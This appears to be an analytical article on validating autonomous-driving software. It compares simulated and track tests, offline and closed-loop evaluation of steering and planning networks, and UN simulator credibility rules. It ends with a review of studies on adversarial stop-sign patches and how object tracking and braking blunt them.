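The results still suggest that the simulator's labels carry information. If they carried none, the six unsafe runs would be spread at random over the 23, and there would be about a 0.9% chance of at least five falling among the eight runs of F1 and F2. This calculation also treats the runs as independent, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.

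The study did not compare its tests with randomly chosen ones. Since only 2% of the simulated tests failed, seven random tests would have had about a 13% chance of including at least one of those failures. But random tests might fail on the track without having failed in simulation, as M3 did, and nobody knows how often that happens. Running a few random cases on the same day would have given a better idea of how much track time the search saves.

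### Measuring the gap between simulation and track

A simulated run and a track run can differ for several reasons. The car may start from a slightly different place because of a GPS error, or the dummy may start late. The simulator may get the car's motion wrong or produce unrealistic sensor data. Apollo may also run at a different speed on the simulation computer than on the one in the car.

To remove the errors in timing and position, the researchers took four track runs with accurate GPS records, worked out the actual parameter values from the recordings, and simulated each run five times with those values. A perfect simulator would have reproduced the real car's path.

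They compared the paths with two measures. The *Skorokhod distance* gives the worst deviation between two paths, in space or time. For paths x and y, it is

D(x, y) = min over r of max( max |r(t) − t|, max ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

where r is a *retiming*, a rule that matches each moment t of the first run with a moment r(t) of the second and never goes backwards. The first term is the largest shift in time and the second is the largest distance between the matched positions. The formula uses the retiming that makes the larger of these two as small as possible. A path that differs from another by 1 metre at a single point has a distance of 1, and a delay of 1 second counts as much as an error of 1 metre.

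*Dynamic time warping* also stretches the time axis to match the two runs, but then averages the deviation over the whole path. The normalised average is close to 0 if two paths differ by 1 metre at only one point out of many, and 1 if they differ by 1 metre everywhere.

| Track run | Real and simulated: Skorokhod | Real and simulated: time warping | Between simulations: Skorokhod | Between simulations: time warping |
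|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 1.39 | 3.67 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 3.29 | 0.26 |

(There is no S3 among the seven cases, so the label in the second row is presumably a mistake.)

On average, the simulated paths were about a metre from the real ones, but the worst deviations were 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The largest was in the run with the collision. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope correctly.

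These deviations are too large for a safety guarantee in the simulator to hold on the road. In principle, the Skorokhod distance allows such a guarantee. If every real run stays within a distance ε of some simulated run, and the simulated runs satisfy a requirement with enough margin to absorb ε, the real runs satisfy it too. With an ε of 5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 metres in reality, even if the simulated pedestrian moved exactly as the real one did. The best simulated distance in the seven cases was 5.95 metres. The guarantee also needs an ε that holds for every possible run, which four measured runs cannot establish.

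The simulations also differed when repeated with identical parameters. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A test that passes once in simulation may therefore fail the next time. Fremont and colleagues suggest measuring this variation before choosing track tests, because cases that vary little should be easier to reproduce on the track. Large variation may also mean that the driving software is too sensitive to small differences.

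### Why the car failed

The researchers replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs in a program that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans. They attributed one failure to perception, one to prediction and four to planning.

In the perception failure, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which led to the collision. In the prediction failure, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it drove on. In the four planning failures, which include the near miss in M3, Apollo's plan kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and passing first.

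Most of the faults arose after the neural networks had detected the pedestrian, so testing those networks alone would have found at most one of the six. However, the one perception failure caused the only collision, so a count of faults does not show which are most harmful. The planner may also have contributed to the collision. The car had already braked for the dummy and was inching forward, and a more cautious planner might have kept waiting for someone who had disappeared from view in the middle of the road.

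Fremont and colleagues describe these causes as hypotheses. They did not repeat the failed runs with a perfect detector or planner, as the researchers had done with the network's estimates for TaxiNet. They also explain only the track failures, so it isn't clear whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. If F1 failed in simulation because of poor planning and on the track because of a missed detection, the agreement between simulation and track would partly be luck.

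The same group later tested Apollo again in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), which reports failures in a wider variety of traffic scenes. Those tests ran only in simulation, so they don't show how many of the failures would occur in a real car.

### Learned simulators

The copy of GoMentum combined recorded scenery with a conventional physics program that calculated how the car moved. In some newer simulators, a neural network also learns the movement from data. Such a network, called a *world model*, predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action, such as braking.

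A realistic picture is weak evidence that such a simulator is accurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that convincing images may hide errors in cause and effect or in physics. It also points out that physics simulators and learned simulators rest on different assumptions. The designers of a physics simulator can state the conditions under which its equations hold, whereas a learned simulator depends on what its training data contained and how well it generalises from that data.

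According to Wang and colleagues, the value of evidence from testing a driving system with a world model depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system and covers the relevant conditions. Suppose that a company trains both its driving network and its world model on the same recordings, in which pedestrians almost never hesitate. The driving network may then predict that a pedestrian will keep walking, and the simulated pedestrian will do so. The car passes the test because both networks learned from recordings with too few hesitating pedestrians. A track test with a dummy that stops halfway across would reveal the problem.

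### Tests on the car's own computer

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs on the kind of computer a car would carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and receives the steering and braking commands. This reproduces delays and computing errors that a simulation on an ordinary workstation can miss, including the timing differences that Fremont and colleagues listed as a possible cause of the gap between their simulation and track results.

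In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) deliberately introduced faults into tests of this kind. They delayed or dropped camera frames, misaligned the cameras, and flipped single bits in the processors. One of their driving systems, which had separate parts for perception, planning and control, completed 97% of its overtaking tests when 1% of its camera frames were missing, but only 55% when 10% were missing. In tests where it only followed another vehicle, the same increase lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 94%. Missing frames do much more harm in some manoeuvres than in others, so their effect has to be tested in the whole system.

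Because preparing such tests by hand takes a long time, Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to rewrite an ordinary Scenic program so that the scene reproduces the effects of a given fault. On 200 new combinations of scene and fault, about 89% of its programs for this driving system compiled and ran, compared with about 55% for a language model without this training. The generated tests showed the same general trends as the hand-made ones but were milder in the hardest case. With 10% of the frames missing, the driving system completed 62% of the generated overtaking tests, compared with 55% of the hand-made ones.

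This study used the laboratory set-up as its standard of comparison, but the roads and camera pictures in that set-up were still simulated. Using the real computer would not have corrected the sharp turn in the GoMentum simulation.

### What UN rules ask of a simulator

Manufacturers now want regulators to accept simulated tests as part of the evidence that a car is safe. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on the same rules twice, once for each of two international agreements with different members.

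Neither vote made the rules binding immediately. Under the first agreement, from 1958, countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the second agreement, from 1998, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Members are expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that they can decline if they give notice of the reason.

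According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. These criteria apply to the whole *toolchain*, meaning the simulator and the other software that produces the results. The law firm Sidley's summary of an earlier draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says toolchains must be credible and understood well enough for others to rely on their results and stated limitations. A proposed amendment from June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

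For the GoMentum study, such a document might give the scope as one junction, one car and a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second. The limitations listed would include the overly sharp turn, the variation between identical simulations, and worst-case deviations of 5 to 11 metres or seconds.

It is less clear how accurate a simulator has to be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected to the credibility requirements in its comments on the draft. It said they go into great detail, down to the qualifications of individual staff, but set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The group has an interest in lighter rules, although it supported adopting this one. Its point about the missing benchmark is fair, because a manufacturer could document a 5-metre error perfectly and still not know whether an assessor would accept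 it.

A guidance document on the rules may clarify some of this, but it was still under revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A UN workshop in May on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules also left basic questions unresolved. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still need agreement.

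The accuracy a simulator needs depends on how close the car comes to failing, so a single accuracy requirement for all simulators would be hard to justify. If a simulated car stays 20 metres from every pedestrian, an error of 5 metres makes little difference. In M3, the simulated car cleared the limit by 3.35 metres, which is less than the smallest worst-case deviation the researchers measured. A more useful rule would require a track run whenever the simulated margin is smaller than the measured error. That rule would have required track runs for all seven GoMentum cases.

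## Steering networks tested alone and while driving

Driving tests are slow, whether in a simulator or on a track. It is much faster to run a network on recorded pictures and measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Researchers call this an *offline* test, and they call a test in which the network drives in closed loop an *online* test. If offline errors predicted driving failures, developers could skip most of the driving tests.

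### Three networks in 90 simulated drives

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on Autumn and Chauffeur, two networks that turn camera pictures directly into steering angles. They used 50 simulated drives. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), they added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 drives.

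All three networks had learned from a dashboard video labelled with the human driver's steering angles. Their average errors on a second video were small, at 0.85° for Autumn, 1.4° for Chauffeur and 1.0° for Komanda. The simulated drives were more varied than the videos, with 32 attributes such as the shape of the road, the weather and roadside buildings.

For the offline test, the simulator produced the pictures and correct steering angles for each drive. The researchers then calculated the network's mean absolute error:

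MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n

where θᵢ is the correct angle for picture i and θ̂ᵢ is the network's answer. An average of 2.5° or more counted as a failure. In the online test, the network steered the car itself, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Failed both tests | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Passed both | Disagreement |
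|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 | 40 | 1 | 13 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 57 | 0 | 18 | 63% |
| Komanda | 23 | 53 | 1 | 13 | 60% |

In the first study, the tests had disagreed in 44% of drives for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur.

A large offline error reliably predicted an online failure. Of the 76 offline failures in the table, 74 were also online failures, and in the other two the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail. Passing offline made an online failure only slightly less likely. The networks failed 77% of the online tests in which they had passed offline, compared with 83% of all online tests. In one drive, the steering error was below 1° on every picture, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

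### How small errors add up

Ul Haq and colleagues explain such cases by the accumulation of errors, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its front and rear axles are 2.5 metres apart. If the front wheels point at an angle δ to the car, its heading changes at a rate of

(v / L) · tan δ

where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. With δ = 1°, the car turns by 4° every second. The sideways drift grows with the square of the time, because the car points further and further away from the road.

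Imagine two networks that each process 20 pictures per second. Network A always steers 1° too far to the right. Network B is off by 3° on every picture, alternating between right and left.

| | Average error | Off-centre after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1° | 0.35 m | 1.39 m | 3.13 m |
| Network B | 3° | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide crosses the line once it is 0.85 metres off-centre. Network A's car crosses it after 1.6 seconds. Network B's errors nearly cancel out, although its car drifts slowly to the right because the first error was in that direction. The average error therefore ranks the two networks in the wrong order, and a tester who set a limit of 2.5° on it would accept A and reject B.

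Alternating errors are harmless here only because they alternate quickly. If network B changed direction once a second, the car would cross the line before the first change. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) warns that planned paths can destabilise a car's control when they are inconsistent over time.

The calculation assumes that a network makes the same error wherever the car is. In a real drive, the next pictures show that the car has drifted, and the network may steer back. Suppose network A added 2° of correction for every metre off-centre, and also corrected the car's angle to the road firmly enough to stop it swinging from side to side. The car would then settle half a metre right of centre, much as a constant error shifts TaxiNet's aircraft to a parallel line. A recording made by a good driver contains few pictures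 from the edge of the lane, so an offline test on it is a poor measure of how well a network recovers.

The same formula casts doubt on the 2.5° limit. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car points 2.5° away from the road and drives straight. But if the front wheels stay turned, an error of about 0.6° is enough to move the car in this example one metre, and 2.5° would move it more than 4 metres. The offline test was therefore probably too lenient, which would account for some of the disagreement. They say that halving the limit does not change their conclusion, but 1.25° is still about twice the 0.6° given by the formula. Their other evidence does not depend on the limits. For all three networks, the rank correlation between the offline error and the car's largest distance from the centre was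 below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both measures put the drives in the same order.

### A replication with a model car

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeats the first study and criticizes how it measured offline errors. The correct steering angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which stays in its lane and so never encounters the images that a drifting network receives. Averaging errors over a whole drive can also hide a short burst of large ones.

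They trained Autumn and Chauffeur to steer a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model car, around an 11-metre printed track at up to 1.4 metres per second, and trained separate versions for a simulated copy of the track. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera pictures with effects such as noise, blur and artificial fog. They examined only the three seconds before the car left the road. For each picture, they found the most similar one from a human's drive along the same part of the track, and used the human's steering angle as the correct answer.

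Measured this way, the offline and online results agreed in 94% of the simulated tests for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. With the physical car, they agreed in 83% of the tests for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. Each figure comes from 36 tests, half of them failures. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole drives in the simulator, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and nine of Chauffeur's. With the three-second window and the new labels, it missed two of Autumn's and none of Chauffeur's.

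This is good evidence that steering errors usually become large before a car leaves the road. It is much weaker evidence that offline tests can predict failures, because a tester can choose the right three seconds only after a driving test has shown when the car failed. Corrupted pictures can also cause large errors immediately, so these failures may not be typical of a slow drift like network A's. Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline errors are highly correlated with real-world failures, a stronger claim than their study design supports. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, called offline testing of driving networks "ineffective in production".

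The physical tests also produced false alarms, in four of Autumn's 18 normal drives and five of Chauffeur's. When the researchers examined Autumn's false alarms, they found that the network and the human had simply driven differently. In one case, the network began a left turn slightly earlier. An offline test counts any difference as an error, even if both ways of driving are safe.

### What an offline filter would save

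Each simulated drive in the 2021 study could take 20 to 30 minutes on a powerful desktop computer, and all the experiments together took about 350 hours. If the researchers had run the offline tests first and driven only the cases that passed, they would have skipped 76 of the 270 drives (28%) and wrongly counted two of those as failures. They would still have had to run the other 194 drives, 150 of which failed.

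Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which an offline result alone would be enough. They used a program that learns simple rules from test results, then ran more drives to check each rule. The best rule for predicting when offline and online results would agree applied to Chauffeur on straight roads in paved surroundings, and it was right only 71% of the time. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed about 95% of the time. The rules differed between networks, so a developer could not reuse them for a new one.

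Offline tests are still a sensible first step because they can expose a badly trained network within minutes. But the results don't support using a low average error to decide which networks or roads don't need a driving test.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

In a system with a separate object detector and planner, a tester can check without driving the car whether a detection error would change its plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) uses this idea to score detectors. Ordinary accuracy scores penalise missing a distant parked car as heavily as missing a car braking just ahead.

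Their planner is a neural network trained on recorded paths of real vehicles. It receives a map and the objects detected over the last two seconds. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it gives a probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid. The score takes three steps:

1. Give the planner the true objects, and record its probabilities P.
2. Give it the objects that the detector found, and record its probabilities Q.
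3. Measure how far Q differs from P at each future moment, and add up the results.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all squares x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large if Q gives little probability to something that P considers likely.

In an invented example, the car can end up in only two squares, one if it brakes and one if it carries on. Given the true objects, the planner assigns braking a probability of 90%. When the detector misses the car ahead, that probability falls to 20%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. In a second scene, the detector misses a parked car far from the road, and the probability of braking might change only from 10% to 9%, a divergence of about 0.0006. Ordinary scoring would count one missed car in each case.

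Philion and colleagues tested the planner-based score on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the score became much worse if the vehicles were close or fast, while a standard detection score hardly changed. They also showed people scenes on which the two scores disagreed, and people agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time. This is evidence that the score matches human judgement, but the study did not test whether detectors with better scores cause fewer crashes.

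Faults in the planner also distort the score. If the planner has learned to ignore pedestrians waiting at the kerb, a detector that misses all of them isn't penalised. The planner in this study was only moderately accurate, with its most likely position on average 1.27 metres from where the car really went. A perfect detector scores zero with any planner, so the score can't reveal a dangerous one, such as the planner behind most of Apollo's failures at GoMentum. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises developers to verify the planner first, and to compare scores only if they come from the same planner.

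A different plan is not necessarily more dangerous. Braking for a phantom object on an empty road can score about the same as failing to brake for a real one, so a tester needs a system specification to judge the harm, like the one used for the weights based on robustness values. The calculation also assumes that the car gets no new pictures during the four seconds and that other road users don't react to it. It therefore leaves out accumulating errors, but it needs far less computing than a simulated drive.

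### Open-loop scores for end-to-end models

An *end-to-end* driving model is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. Researchers usually call offline tests of these models open-loop. The traditional open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models tested both alone and while driving. Across seven models, a model's distance from the human's path barely predicted how well it drove. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt drove best, with a distance of 0.92 metres. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in its table give −0.14. With only seven models, neither differs clearly from zero. The paper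 also cites a 2024 study in which a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on a popular dataset.

A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything or leave the road, and scores progress, comfort and time to collision. The other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does. Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes where other road users react to the car. The rank correlation across eight models was 0.90.

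This is a large improvement, but eight models with different sensors and network designs are a small sample, and a single model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. The score also combines safety with progress, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a model that finishes a route after hitting one pedestrian gets the same score as one that stops safely halfway.

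The two tests also ranked some models differently. SafeDrive was third of eight in NAVSIM, with the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to SafeDrive's caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because, by their account, the version of the rules used for these eight models reports slow driving separately from the main score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the models that beat it in Bench2Drive.

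Harder scenes may make open-loop tests more informative. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilt varied real traffic in a simulator, the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst, but UniAD and VAD did not rank consistently across the two kinds of test. Two surveys from 2026 recommend using open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these scores can't measure accumulated errors or a model's ability to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises researchers to combine at least one test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

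Open-loop tests might be more reliable for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report that closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error within one family of networks, but not across different designs. Even within one model, the pattern may not hold after retraining. Retrained AutoVLA planned better in open loop but hit the pedestrian more often when it drove.

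## Stop signs altered to deceive a detector

The steering networks made small errors that added up until the car left its lane. Attacks on stop signs cause much larger errors, yet the car may still stop in time. An attacker sticks a printed pattern, or *patch*, on a stop sign so that a car's object detector misses the sign. Researchers who design patches usually report how often the detector misses the sign in single pictures, which doesn't show whether a car would run it.

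Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often several published attacks hid a stop sign from the detector and whether they made a simulated car cross the stop line. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of pictures on average, but none of the attacks made the car cross the line.

### Between the detector and the brakes

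The tests included the parts of a driving system that act on the detector's output. A tracker links detections from successive pictures into a *track*, an estimate of where an object is and how it is moving. It starts a track only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. A planner from Baidu's Apollo then determines when the car should stop, and a controller from openpilot operates the brakes.

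A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a has a braking distance of v²/(2a). With the study's hardest braking, 6 m/s², the car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the car is already closer to the sign than its braking distance when the tracker first registers it, the car cannot stop in time.

Wang and colleagues chose these three speeds because they are common on American roads with stop signs. They also placed the sign at the roadside. Earlier researchers had often moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane would not do. The specification was that the car must not cross the stop line.

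### Filmed signs in a simulated street

For each of four object detectors, the researchers chose the most effective published attack they could find. These attacks were RP₂, SIB and FTE. The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road on sunny days and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this distance into nine ranges and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each.

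The researchers then used SVL, the driving simulator from the GoMentum study (there called LGSVL). The simulator has the sign's exact position, so it can supply a correct detection for every frame. They randomly deleted detections at the miss rate they had measured on the road. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the filmed frames at some distance, they deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The tracker, planner and controller ran in closed loop, with ten runs at each speed.

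| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Plain sign missed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The third column is the attack success rate reported in the study, averaged over the nine distance ranges. The fourth is the same average calculated from the study's results for an unaltered sign, and comparing the two makes the attacks look much weaker. YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time and the sign with the RP₂ patch 71.2% of the time, so the patch added less than five percentage points. Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 hardly ever found either sign, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered one slightly more often. The largest difference between the two columns was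 15 percentage points, for FTE against YOLO v5.

### Why the simulated car stopped

Wang and colleagues found that the tracker always had a track of the sign before the car reached its braking distance. The patches worked best on distant signs, when the car still had plenty of time. These are the detection rates for YOLO v3 with and without the SIB patch:

| Distance (m) | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
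|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign detected | 100% | 100% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Altered sign detected | 100% | 90.4% | 38.2% | 0% |

At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Just before that point, the detector still found the altered sign in nine frames out of ten.

A detector's average miss rate is a poor guide to whether it will miss a stop sign throughout a car's approach, even when the rate doesn't vary with distance. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, and the car records 20 frames before it reaches its braking distance. If misses were independent between frames, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004.

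Successive real frames are not independent, because they show the same patch in nearly the same light from nearly the same angle. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will therefore probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where a single cause such as glare determines the result in all 20 frames, the chance of missing the sign in every frame is 60%.

A single detection may not be enough either, because with the tracker settings the study took from Apollo, a track starts only after four detections in a row. If each frame independently has a 40% chance of a detection, 20 frames will contain four in a row only about a quarter of the time. The rule protects the car from false detections, but it also helps an attacker hide a sign.

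The zeros in the first table are also uncertain. Each attack was run ten times at each of three speeds, and by the exact 95% interval used for the GoMentum runs, no violations in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. Some of the zeros may come from fewer runs. In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car also ran past plain signs, which were 30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2 and 35 mph for YOLO v3. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% they report for plain signs at all three speeds. If the RP₂ result comes only from the ten runs at 25 mph, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

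### Conditions in which attacks caused failures

The study's conclusion that none of the earlier attacks affected the whole system is too broad, because some of its own tests found failures. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². The car crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving program. It never crossed the line when braking at 6 m/s².

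The patch may not have caused all of these violations, because a car that brakes gently may be going too fast to stop in time once its detector finds even a plain sign. Braking at 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and beyond 35 metres YOLO v5 found a plain sign in no more than about a quarter of frames. The study gives no plain-sign results for these settings.

The researchers also tested a published attack that uses a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, with rates from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. They again reported no runs with an ordinary shirt for comparison.

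Wang and colleagues then designed new stop-sign attacks with the whole system in mind, which raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Knowledge of the system can therefore help testers find dangers as well as rule them out. One of the new attacks hid the sign from YOLO v5 only 62.3% of the time, yet the car crossed the line in all ten runs at 35 mph. RP₂ was harmless even though it hid the sign from YOLO v2 71.2% of the time, so a developer who ranked the attacks by how often they fooled the detector would rank RP₂ above the new attack.

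### Copied attacks and injected detections

A copy of an attack can fail even if the original would work. None of the original researchers could provide source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP₂ and FTE. For SIB, they printed sign images shared by its designers. The RP₂ copy seems faithful because its success rate at distances up to 30 feet was 61.0%, compared with 63.5% in the original paper.

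The result for the SIB attack on Faster R-CNN is more doubtful. The attack hid the sign in about 47% of frames beyond 40 metres and in none at shorter distances. The researchers suspect that their version of the detector was trained differently from the one the attack was made for. Because the copied attack didn't fool the detector at shorter distances, this result doesn't show whether the rest of the system would have compensated.

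Injecting detection rates measured from film avoids errors in how a simulator draws the sign. A simulator may get the patch's colours or sharpness wrong, and a patch that relies on fine detail may then fail because of the rendering. But the injected detections record only whether the detector found the sign and leave out errors in the sign's estimated position. The footage was also filmed only on sunny days and with a phone's camera.

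The program also deleted detections independently in each frame. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 65% of frames, and six misses in a row delete its track. If the misses are independent, the chance that six given consecutive frames are all misses is 0.65⁶, or about 8%. If the misses come in long runs, the chance could approach 65%. Random deletion therefore tends to make existing tracks too hard to erase, although it can also make new ones too hard to start. Replaying the filmed sequences of hits and misses would have avoided the problem.

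Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from the SVL simulator matched physical tests well. At GoMentum, however, the simulator's worst errors were large compared with a braking distance of 15 metres. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, a preliminary report by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), included plans for further tests on a vehicle-sized research chassis. The 2023 study used only simulated driving, and Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real systems remains unclear.

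### Remembering what the camera saw

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, had already explained why tracking protects a car. They used settings recommended for a camera that takes 30 frames per second. Under these settings, the car starts tracking an object after six detections in a row and stops after 60 misses in a row. To erase an object that the car is already tracking, an attack has to fool the detector for two seconds. Even an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames has only about a 30% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row, if the frames are independent.

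At 30 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in two seconds. If it keeps tracking a sign for that long after the last detection, a car that detects the sign once at 40 metres will still be tracking it when it reaches its braking distance, even if the detector never finds the sign again. Uber's software in Tempe lost this protection whenever an object's label changed.

The same memory also preserves errors. Jia and colleagues found that two or three misleading frames were usually enough to corrupt a track, and that the error persisted after the detector had recovered. A car could brake hard because its tracker wrongly shows a parked vehicle moving into its lane, or it could lose track of a vehicle ahead. The study used 20 recorded video clips without a planner or brakes, so its results don't show how often a car would crash.

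A shorter memory would clear such errors sooner but make real objects easier to erase. The best length depends on which is more dangerous, missing a real object or reacting to a false one, and on how often the detector makes each error. A tester can measure both only by running the whole system.

### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers don't usually publish their detectors or tracking rules, so researchers have to put an altered sign in front of a car and see how it reacts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car, using altered speed-limit signs.

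Later tests suggest that successful attacks don't carry over easily from one system to another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some published attacks work reliably against certain functions of commercial sign-recognition systems but don't generalise to others. A test of sign recognition alone doesn't show whether the car would have stopped.

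Commercial systems commonly remember a sign after detecting it, a design that the paper calls *spatial memorization*. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a system has to fool the detector in every frame from the moment the sign becomes visible, while one who wants it to detect a false sign may need to succeed only once. If the system has an independent 5% chance of accepting a false sign in each frame, it has a 64% chance of accepting the sign at least once in 20 frames.

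False signs may be the greater weakness of cars that remember detected signs for a long time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false stop signs made a car stop in closed-loop simulations, not in tests on commercial cars. The car's software recognised the signs produced by the paper's new attack from far away, so they stayed effective over a long sequence of frames. An unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision on a fast road.

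### Other protections and their costs

Changing when and how hard a car brakes can also make it safer. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that an adjusted braking strategy allowed a simulated car to stop a few metres before an altered sign. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results at 35 mph, where harder braking shortened the stopping distance from 36 to 20 metres and eliminated the violations caused by the published attack. However, harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react.

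Some driving programs check a network's output against other information. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs from a public competition. Two of the programs compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. In some tests, a patch misled the network, but the GPS rule or the steering controller overrode its output. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked on several programs, but steering attacks had to overcome safeguards specific to each one.

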